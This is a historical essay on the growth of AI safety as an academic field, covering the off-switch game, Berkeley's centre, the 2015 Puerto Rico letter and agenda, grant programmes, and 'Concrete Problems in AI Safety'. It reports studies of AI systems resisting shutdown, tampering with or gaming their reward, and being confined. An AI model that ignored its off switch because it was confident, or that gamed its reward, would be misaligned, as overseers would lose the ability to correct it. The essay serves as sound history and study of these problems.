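
The robot doesn't need to be programmed to obey. It waits because the human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

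$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

This is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4, but if the human is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. If *p* is the robot's probability that the action is good and *e* is the human's chance of error, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

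That would be fine if the robot were always right to be sure. Ryan Carey made the main published objection in a 2018 conference paper. He argued that programmers make mistakes too, and that a mistaken belief about human preferences can remove the robot's reason to accept being switched off. For example, suppose such a mistake makes the robot 99% sure that a harmful action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it goes ahead with an action that people would need the switch to stop.

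Programmers could try to prevent this by having the robot consider a very wide range of possible preferences. But safety would then depend on getting that range right, which is not much easier than writing down a good objective. Carey wanted machines that would accept shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as engineers having correctly built one small component they could check.

Russell has sometimes overstated the result. He told de Quetteville that his principles are "guarantees that the software is beneficial to you" and that the software will let people switch it off. The game supports this only if the robot has a roughly correct model of the human and remains uncertain enough.

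Work such as "The Off-Switch Game" helped make AI risk a respectable subject, because a doctoral student could change an assumption in the paper's model and prove something new.

### A centre and a book

On 29 August 2016 Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), headed by Russell, announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that it chose Russell because he seemed more focused on reducing the risks from AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and because he had a good reputation throughout the field. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as part of AI and machine learning.

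The grant was about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he wouldn't have announced a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy saw only a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers. It renewed its support in January 2021 with a grant that Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists at $11,955,246 over five years.

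Grants like this can weaken a professor's warnings as evidence, but Russell had publicly committed himself more than two years earlier, so the money can't explain why he spoke up.

*Human Compatible* followed in 2019. Russell wrote it for general readers but hoped it would also convince AI specialists to rethink their assumptions. It persuaded at least one eminent researcher, Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty. Pearl wrote on the cover that the book had "made me a convert", and he contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Cover praise is advertising, but Pearl was unusually open that it mattered to him who made the argument.

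Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), also thought the book mattered partly as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing about. Russell didn't think he had won them over. He adapted a chapter for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

### Others who took the question seriously

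Bart Selman is a more revealing case than Russell because he had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 AAAI panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He now saw a change among "a good fraction" of AI researchers.

Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning that assumed something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Selman described Thrun's robot car Stanley as driving around "blind" in 2005. Once perception started to work, engineers could connect it to the older methods. Much of the improvement came from neural networks, which used ideas from the mid-1980s with vastly more data and computing power. Many researchers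 had given up on them, and nobody had predicted their success. Selman also pointed to commercial interest from companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu, on a scale the field had never seen.

None of these reasons involves persuasion by an advocate. Selman's account suggests that progress in AI would have changed some minds even without Russell or the institutes. Advocates may still have influenced how researchers acted on their new concern, since Selman saw no consensus on what to do. He doubted that the field could restrict its underlying technologies, and preferred to build safeguards into AI systems. He labelled this approach "Friendly AI by design (Russell)", which placed the name of a Berkeley professor next to Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI".

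Eric Horvitz, the other chair of the panel, kept his middle position. He doubted that the office assistants he was building could lead to anything that takes over the world. A radio reporter summed up his view by saying that this would be like a kite evolving into a 747. But Horvitz told the same reporter that even a small chance justified some effort. Thomas Dietterich, another panel member, became president of AAAI in 2014. In 2015, he and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control, even if they thought the risk was very small and distant, but should concentrate on nearer problems such as software errors and cyberattacks.

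Francesca Rossi headed the organisation behind the Beijing conference from 2013 to 2015. The Carnegie Council's *Stuart Russell* lists a 2018 panel about the control of AI on which she appeared with Selman and Russell. Shane Legg was already persuaded. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and he expected the risks to become practically important once AI reached human level, which he predicted for the mid-2020s.

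Russell believed that many more researchers shared the concern. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him as saying that senior people who had never expressed any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. We would expect this if researchers were waiting for each other to speak, though people who agreed with Russell were probably the most likely to confide in him.

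Alexander's list in the same essay was strict about researchers' standing but loose about their views. He included only people working in AI or machine learning who were either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or very well-respected scientists at big companies. Each also had to have made several strong statements supporting "some kind of view" about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. Someone who looked forward to a singularity could qualify, as Moravec did. Of the ten living researchers, only Jürgen Schmidhuber was known mainly for neural networks, although Legg's company was building on such networks.

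### The wrong kind of expert

That gap mattered because neural networks were taking over the field. David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, entered the field because of the growing interest in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He was excited that someone as eminent as Russell was speaking out. But he recalls that the researchers around him dismissed Russell as a researcher in "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", the approach based on logic and hand-written rules that came before machine learning.

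This was unfair to Russell, who had worked on machine learning for years. But he hadn't helped create deep learning, and the advances that Selman credited with making researchers more concerned also made Russell look like an expert on an older kind of AI. Journalists increasingly wanted to hear from the people behind deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared a Turing Award for that work, all played down the risk at the time, though Hinton and Bengio eventually reversed themselves. Bengio soon softened enough to say that a few people should probably think about it, but he considered other problems more pressing.

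Krueger is one witness who shares Russell's concern, so he may remember the rejections better than the sympathy, but others have given similar accounts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered such research "very fringe", and the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Air Mail exaggerates when it claims that no one much listened to Russell before ChatGPT, as the full hall in Beijing and the centre at Berkeley show.

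Krueger found that open mockery had become less common by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their work on computer vision.

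## What happened at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and what did its letter say?

In early January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old. The conference was called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". On 11 January, six days after it ended, the institute released an open letter supporting research on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by early 2016, including some who thought AI was very unlikely to escape human control.

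Max Tegmark, the institute's president, traces the conference to a New Year's resolution. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he recalled that he had often complained that people didn't take AI safety seriously, and then promised his wife that he would stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix. He dates the promise to 1 January 2015, but the conference began the next day, so he presumably meant 1 January 2014.

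### Three days in San Juan

Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. Russell and Norvig had written the standard textbook. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, and Francesca Rossi was president of the organisation that ran the field's main international conference. All three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, were also members. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or for Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The advocates' organisations had a less visible role. According to the Future of Life Institute, the money and organisational support came from the institute itself, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded both.

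Most members of the committee were AI researchers, though several already sympathised with concerns about AI risk. Russell and the roboticist Murray Shanahan advised CSER, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had worried about superintelligence since his doctorate.

The caption of the group photograph lists 79 people. At least 18 of them worked for, or had helped found, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute or the centres at Oxford and Cambridge. At least nine, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, worked for Google, which owned DeepMind.

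Five members of Horvitz and Selman's AAAI panel are in the photograph: Selman, Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. Horvitz isn't, but he helped to organise the conference. Counting him, six of the panel's 25 members were involved, and they were not representative of the whole panel. Selman had come to take the warnings more seriously since 2009, and Boden was another of CSER's advisers. David McAllester, who had led the panel's work on control, and Andrew Ng are not in the photograph.

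The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. They called this the Chatham House Rule, though that rule normally lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker. Researchers could therefore admit to a worry, or make fun of one, without being quoted in the press. Because of this promise, the public accounts of the discussion come from people who chose to write one, most of whom had a stake in the conference's success.

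The conference did not turn to superintelligence until late on Sunday afternoon. Saturday began with overview talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, and the afternoon session was about jobs and how to share the economic gains from AI. On Sunday morning the speakers, including Mitchell and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked everyone to save questions about ethics, or about whether such machines would have goals, until four o'clock, when a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began. The conference ended on Monday after a morning on law and ethics.

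This order had some advantages, whether or not the organisers chose it to put sceptics at ease. The participants had spent almost two days together, including two long afternoon breaks on the beach, before anyone had to discuss an intelligence explosion. Economists and lawyers could contribute to two of the four main sessions without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The Sunday evening session was less balanced than its title suggests. Three of its four speakers, Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, were publicly worried about superintelligence. The fourth, Selman, had become less sceptical. Legg and Yudkowsky were on the discussion panel. According to SuperSummary's guide to Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the book treats the announcement of Musk's research donation as the climax of the conference.

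### Four paragraphs

The Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), begins with the state of the field. AI researchers had spent about 20 years on systems that perceive and act, and had had successes in tasks such as recognising speech, classifying images and driving. Small improvements had become worth large sums, which attracted more investment. The signatories saw a "broad consensus" that AI research was progressing steadily and would increasingly affect society. They called the potential benefits huge and thought AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty.

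The signatories mentioned that something could go wrong only after this, when they wrote that research should help people enjoy the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not describe the pitfalls or claim a consensus about danger, as they had about progress.

In the letter's third paragraph, the signatories recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They added that the work should involve economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and that it could start at once.

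The words "extinction", "superintelligence", "risk", "danger" and "safety" do not appear in the letter. "Control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering, and "long-term" only in the name of the AAAI panel. The signatories wanted researchers to keep making AI more capable while also working on its benefit to society. They did not ask anyone to slow down or stop, and they made no requests to governments. In later letters, however, the institute asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months (2023) and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (2025).

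The letter also presents the AAAI panel as a forerunner. This is partly fair, since the panel had wanted research on how complex systems might behave. But the letter doesn't mention that the panel had also doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and had recommended telling the public so.

### The attached agenda

The specific proposals are in a second document with nearly the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). (Daniel Dewey was a researcher at the Oxford institute.) The authors were still revising it after the letter came out, and the version dated 23 January is about eight pages long, excluding references.

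The short-term part, which comes first and is slightly longer, starts with economic questions, such as which jobs machines will take over first and whether GDP will still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. It then covers law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no thanks for the lives saved. Some groups wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but it was unclear whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban.

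"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides the technical work into four kinds. Verification is proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity is making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't do something undesirable. Security is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control is keeping people able to correct it once it is running. The long-term part of the agenda uses the same four headings, so each unfamiliar problem looks like a harder version of a familiar one.

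| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that the core of an operating system won't crash | Proving that a system which rewrites itself will stay safe |
| Validity | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt to clean it up again | A system that manipulates its own reward signal |
| Security | Detecting intruders and malicious software | Building a container for an AI that might misbehave |
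| Control | Passing control between a self-driving car and a person | Designing a system that won't resist being switched off |

A robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, shows how verification and validity differ. Verification proves that "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can be correct but unhelpful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. If ψ is to clean up as much dirt as possible, a robot that can empty its own container will keep dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Its designers should have required a clean floor instead. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because that would need a formal definition of what people find desirable.

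In the long term, mistakes of this kind could do more harm and be harder to avoid. A designer who wanted a powerful system to respect the law would struggle even to write the law as a numerical goal. A literal version would also work badly, because legislators expect people to interpret laws flexibly. A designer could instead train the system with rewards, but a sophisticated system might learn to tamper with the reward signal. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested that systems could learn people's values by watching them, which was Russell's approach.

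Mathematical logic poses a problem for long-term verification. If an AI designs a successor that reasons in a similar way, the obvious method of proving the successor's reasoning reliable fails, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system that could give such an assurance would be inconsistent. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether this problem can be overcome.

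"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" was more tentative about security than about its other three topics. It left open whether progress in AI would help attackers or defenders more. It suggested that if nobody solved validity and control, it might be useful to confine a system while people studied it, and that designing the AI and its container together might be easier than building a container for any AI.

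The agenda's section on control contains most of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, including the robot's reasons to resist being switched off and to gather resources. It presents parts of this argument as other people's claims, using the phrase "it has been argued that". The agenda also cites a talk Omohundro gave at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2007 and calls for work on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction.

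To prepare for the conference, MIRI had written a set of papers on its technical programme. The agenda's references include at least five of MIRI's technical reports, so an AI researcher could now find MIRI's problems in the same document as everyday ones, such as a vacuum cleaner with a badly specified goal.

The passages on an intelligence explosion come at the very end of the agenda's section on control and are mostly quotations. The agenda quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism and its wish for more research, then Horvitz's plan for the hundred-year study at Stanford, in which he asked whether superintelligent systems might escape control and threaten humanity. The agenda doesn't mention a threat to humanity anywhere else. Its own text on the subject proposes only that researchers study it and "extend or critique" what groups such as MIRI had begun.

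"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance even when a fire is unlikely, and a modest amount of research would likewise be worthwhile if the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was more than negligible. The paper argued that few people could confidently call that chance negligible, because experts had been wrong about new technologies before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

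These examples are one-sided because they leave out AI's long history of confident promises that failed. But they only had to support a very modest claim. The probability in the argument is the chance that researchers will *build* human-level AI, and a reader could accept that this chance was substantial and still expect people to control the AI easily.

### What a signature was worth

The letter and its research agenda allowed people to sign for different reasons. The letter offers the agenda only as "many examples" of useful research, so signatories didn't have to approve of every item. Yann LeCun could sign without giving up his doubts about an AI uprising, since nothing in the letter contradicted them. Someone who cared only about self-driving cars could sign too. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni both signed, and the agenda's short-term section even quoted their 1994 warning that society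 would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

LeCun signed the letter, but that did not mean he would become more worried about AI. Hinton and Bengio also signed, and by 2023 both were publicly fearful about AI, but Fortune (2023) reported that LeCun still disagreed with them.

A signature on a mild letter is weak evidence that the signer is seriously worried about losing control of AI. Suppose that one senior AI researcher in five is seriously worried, and that 90% of the worried researchers would sign this letter, along with 60% of the others. Out of 100 researchers, 18 worried ones and 48 others would sign. By Bayes' rule, an outsider who sees a signature should raise their estimate of the chance that the signer is worried from 20% to 27%.

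Now suppose the letter warned of extinction and half of the worried researchers would sign it, but only 2% of the others would. About 12 researchers would sign, and each would have an 86% chance of being worried.

(These numbers are only illustrations.)

The organisers therefore had to choose between getting many signatures and getting signatures that showed what the signatories believed. A mild letter is better for encouraging researchers who are waiting for their colleagues to speak. After January 2015, a doctoral student who wanted to work on the control of AI could show a supervisor that the president of AAAI and the heads of several leading laboratories thought research of this general kind was important. The letter made it common knowledge that respectable people supported the research, but left unclear how many of them were worried about losing control of AI.

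The Future of Life Institute (2016) says it checks that signatures are real by using email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member or volunteer on its vetting team. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signatory or the signatory has made a public declaration.

The number of signatures grew quickly. On the day of release, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Early press coverage, such as CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, put the total at more than 1,000. It was nearly 7,000 when the winter 2015 issue of AI Magazine went to press. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a later version of the agenda, reports over 8,000, and the institute's website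 now lists 11,251.

These totals are a poor guide to what AI researchers thought. In a note to the printed letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the magazine's editor wrote that signatories described themselves as, among other things, filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. The list of early signatories is a better guide. It doesn't include Ng, but it does include eight of the 25 members of the AAAI panel. Six of them had taken part in the conference or helped organise it, and the other two were Etzioni and Alan Mackworth.

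AAAI, whose panel had once recommended reassuring the public, published both the letter and the agenda in its AI Magazine. The agenda ran as a ten-page article and the letter ran under letters to the editor, which did not make it the society's official position. AAAI's publication record lists the letter under Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and seven others (2015), all of them AI researchers or founders of AI companies. Tegmark was the contact for questions but is not among the ten. The editor wrote that the early signatories appeared in the order they had signed. If so, the order happened to favor academic credentials, with textbook authors and society presidents at the top and most of the Future of Life Institute's founders near the bottom.

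### A warning in the newspapers

Journalists treated the letter as a warning anyway. The day after its release, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, said the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The letter contains no such pledge. Gizmodo ran a similar headline, *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, but the article did point out that the signatories weren't asking for a ban.

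The institute did little to correct this. Its announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), credits the signatories with an argument about "rapid progress", while the letter describes research as "progressing steadily". It also lists CNET as sample coverage. Much of the confusion probably came from who had signed. Hawking and Musk had both publicly warned about AI, so a reporter who saw their names on the letter would naturally expect another warning.

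The mild wording also failed to protect the agenda from hostility. People had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and Russell and colleagues added a reply to these critics in the later version that is not in the January 2015 version. They wrote that they "vigorously contest this characterization" and argued that AI researchers had a duty to make sure their work had good effects.

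### What had they agreed on?

Some participants thought the conference was a turning point. In July 2015 MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, predicted that some people would look back on Puerto Rico as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment". He described the atmosphere as electric. But he was writing to supporters the day before a fundraising drive began, and in the same message thanked long-time donors for helping to start the conversation years earlier.

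The agreement he describes is also weaker than it first appears. He was surprised by a consensus "that many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them. A person could share both and still doubt that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, also attended the conference and was more cautious. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he wrote that it might prove to be a pivotal moment. He attributed its timing mainly to recent progress in deep learning and other statistical methods, which had made distant effects on society suddenly seem pressing. He wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away. He also thought the public should take part in the discussion, though the conference was private.

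He had published an earlier version through CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, in the week of the letter. In that version, human-level AI would be "the most transformative invention in human history". This became "the most transformative and potentially risky invention" in the version on the Future of Life Institute's website.

One objection is that people agreed only because the letter's wording was vague. Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about what the signatories had meant to endorse lends this some support. Tegmark's goal of moving "from worrying to working", which SuperSummary quotes from his book, suggests the reply that the letter didn't need to settle how large the danger was.

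That is a good defence of the letter as a way to start research, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both want research on how to build a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. But it doesn't justify citing the signatures as evidence that AI experts were alarmed.

The vagueness also postponed a disagreement about how to spend the money. The agenda doesn't rank its topics or set a budget. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will want to spend most of the money on privacy, car accidents and software errors, while someone who thinks it fairly likely will want to spend much more on control.

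Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2006 about whether a powerful AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Both attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed its letter, and neither had to concede the point to do so.

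## Did the letter and the grants create a research field?

The signatories of the San Juan letter had asked for research, and Elon Musk offered to fund it, promising the Future of Life Institute $10 million as the conference ended. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk was already worried, and many of the signatories would have put it more mildly.

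The grants had little existing work to build on. MIRI estimated that fewer than five people were working full-time on aligning advanced AI in mid-2014. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review put the yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute at about $1 million each, so Musk had promised as much as the two together would spend in five years at that rate.

### Thirty-seven grants

Musk limited the first round to $6 million, spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy read the proposals, decided that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. That made almost $7.2 million available, which fits the "about $7 million" that the Future of Life Institute announced in July 2015 and the $7.1 million in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). But the 37 grants listed in that report add up to $6.7 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.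 The higher figures are probably the money available, and the lower ones what the institute committed or paid. The $11 million in the title of the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes the $4 million of Musk's gift that was left for later.

Nearly 300 applicants had asked for $105 million between them. About one in eight got a grant.

The research agenda attached to the letter didn't rank its topics, and the reviewers spread the money across most of them. Bostrom received the largest grant, $1.5 million for a centre at Oxford and Cambridge to study AI policy. Russell's $342,727 was the most for any research project, and MIRI got $250,000 for its work on superintelligence. But Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan got $200,000 to study how AI might threaten the financial system, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University got $69,000 for a one-day meeting about AI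 and jobs.

Some projects took up problems that Russell had left open. Programs that infer what people want by watching them usually assume that people choose well. Owain Evans, at Oxford, proposed methods that allow for procrastination and impulsiveness. Thomas Dietterich wanted AI systems to notice situations that their designers hadn't foreseen, and then to act cautiously and ask for help.

Dietterich and three other recipients, David Parkes, Bart Selman and Manuela Veloso, had sat on the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09. They didn't have to change their minds to apply. Veloso's grant, for example, was for making robots explain their decisions, which is useful whether or not robots ever escape control.

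Open Philanthropy considered the grant programme the first formal call for mainstream academic work on the subject, but thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. Researchers may also have relabelled existing work. A commenter on the online essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspected that a university given money for a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would spend it on its professors' existing work and add "AGI safety" to the press release. The commenter thought it better to fund specific projects and judge each on its merits. The institute did fund projects, but professors can relabel those too.

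A more obvious weakness of the round was that only one of the 37 project titles mentioned deep networks, even though deep learning was transforming AI. That project, by Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech, was about predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy thought one reason might be that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and a grant that small may not have been worth the paperwork for a large laboratory.

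A second round in 2018 was smaller and more narrowly about AGI. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants. The two largest, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, for work on governing AI, and to Marcus Hutter, at the Australian National University, for work on the mathematics of controlling it. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, said the first round had by then supported over 40 papers. That is a respectable number for a few million dollars, but without work by other researchers it would be a tiny field.

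### Accidents with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) did more than any other paper to define the new field, and it came largely from company laboratories. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, which Musk had recently helped to found. The other two, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, were at Stanford and Berkeley. Steinhardt and Christiano had each received one of the grants, and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on the grant proposals.

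"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from designing a machine learning system badly. A designer might give the system the wrong objective, or know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system might do damage because it is still learning or has learned from the wrong data. The paper divided these failures into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

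**Side effects.** If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that is in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else that might break. A more general solution is to penalise change itself:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the room's current state, $s_t$, differs from its starting state, $s_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This robot would also try to stop people from moving anything, so it would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But it isn't obvious what "nothing" means for a robot that is carrying something heavy, since suddenly going limp could hurt someone. Russell had described the basic fault in 2014, when he warned about variables that people leave out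 of an objective.

**Reward hacking.** A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can close its eyes. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. In a real case, researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that kept time, and the program produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues, who cited this case, thought the problem would get worse as systems became more capable. They worried most about systems rewarded by a person, because such a system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

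**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones. It could ask about every object, but that would make it impractical. Amodei and colleagues proposed a version of reinforcement learning in which the system sees its true reward only occasionally, although its designers judge it on everything it does. It has to learn to predict the reward the rest of the time. For example, the robot might learn from a few detailed inspections that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good predictor of an inspector's verdict, and later that visible dirt is a predictor it can check more easily.

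They suggested testing this on Atari games. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did something similar. They trained programs to play these games by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used this method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

**Safe exploration** means that a robot can learn by trying things, such as different ways to mop, without doing anything dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

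**Distributional shift.** A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office. The general difficulty is that a system learns from inputs with one distribution, $p_0$, and then meets inputs with another, $p^*$. One remedy gives each training example $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

so that examples resembling the new setting count for more. Suppose 1% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser have strong accents, but half its users do. Each accented recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. In a set of 10,000 recordings, the 100 accented ones now count for as much as the other 9,900, so a few odd ones can spoil the result. The method also assumes that the right output for a given input is the same in both settings, which the designer usually can't check. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned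 about systems that fail in a new setting and remain confident. One of their examples was a language model that produces offensive text while confident that it is harmless.

### What made it publishable

For most of the problems, Amodei and colleagues described experiments that a student could start at once. In one, a program would face a new random course of obstacles, such as simulated vases, in every trial, with no explicit instruction to avoid them. A reviewer can judge whether a program knocked over fewer vases than the last one did more easily than they can judge a paper about machines that don't exist.

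*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not rely on the claim about superintelligence that had annoyed many AI researchers. Its introduction says that people can discuss accidents without invoking "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. The paper lists MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. In the Google announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

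In an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn 2016), Amodei said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people had already built. To show why this helped, Conn cited four White House symposia on AI she had watched that summer, where researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then described their own work on control, transparency and bias.

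"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept some of the old concerns. Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example would be a case of reward hacking, and the paper discusses machines that tamper with their own reward. But it leaves out an intelligence explosion and barely mentions the off switch. Part of its respectability therefore came from keeping a distance from the people who had warned about AI risk. That was a reasonable trade-off if the same solutions work for weak and powerful systems, as Amodei and colleagues hoped.

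"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the 2015 letter as one of several calls for work on safety. It gives more credit to informal essays by two of its own authors, which makes it hard to argue that the letter led to the paper. Amodei also described other motives. He had noticed that speech recognisers did well on clear American speech and terribly on accented speech, and he cited the Google photo software that had labelled black people as gorillas.

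Krakovna was delighted with the paper anyway, and *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016) called it a milestone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the paper's list to introduce AI safety, alongside a broader 2022 survey that added monitoring and effects on society.

### A place on the programme

Researchers also need somewhere to present such work. In January 2015, AAAI held its first workshop on AI, ethics and society, organised by Toby Walsh. MIRI presented a paper there on machines that accept correction. Russell spoke to about 500 people at the same AAAI conference about the long-term future of AI, according to the newsletter *2015* (Conn, 2015).

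The AAAI workshop took place in the same month as the Puerto Rico conference, so its organisers must have planned it earlier. The Future of Life Institute's annual report therefore can't be entirely right to present the workshop as a result of the conference. The institute has a better claim to credit for the December 2015 symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Its staff and volunteers helped to organise the symposium, and one panel discussed long-term research. In 2016, a leading machine learning conference had its first workshop on AI safety.

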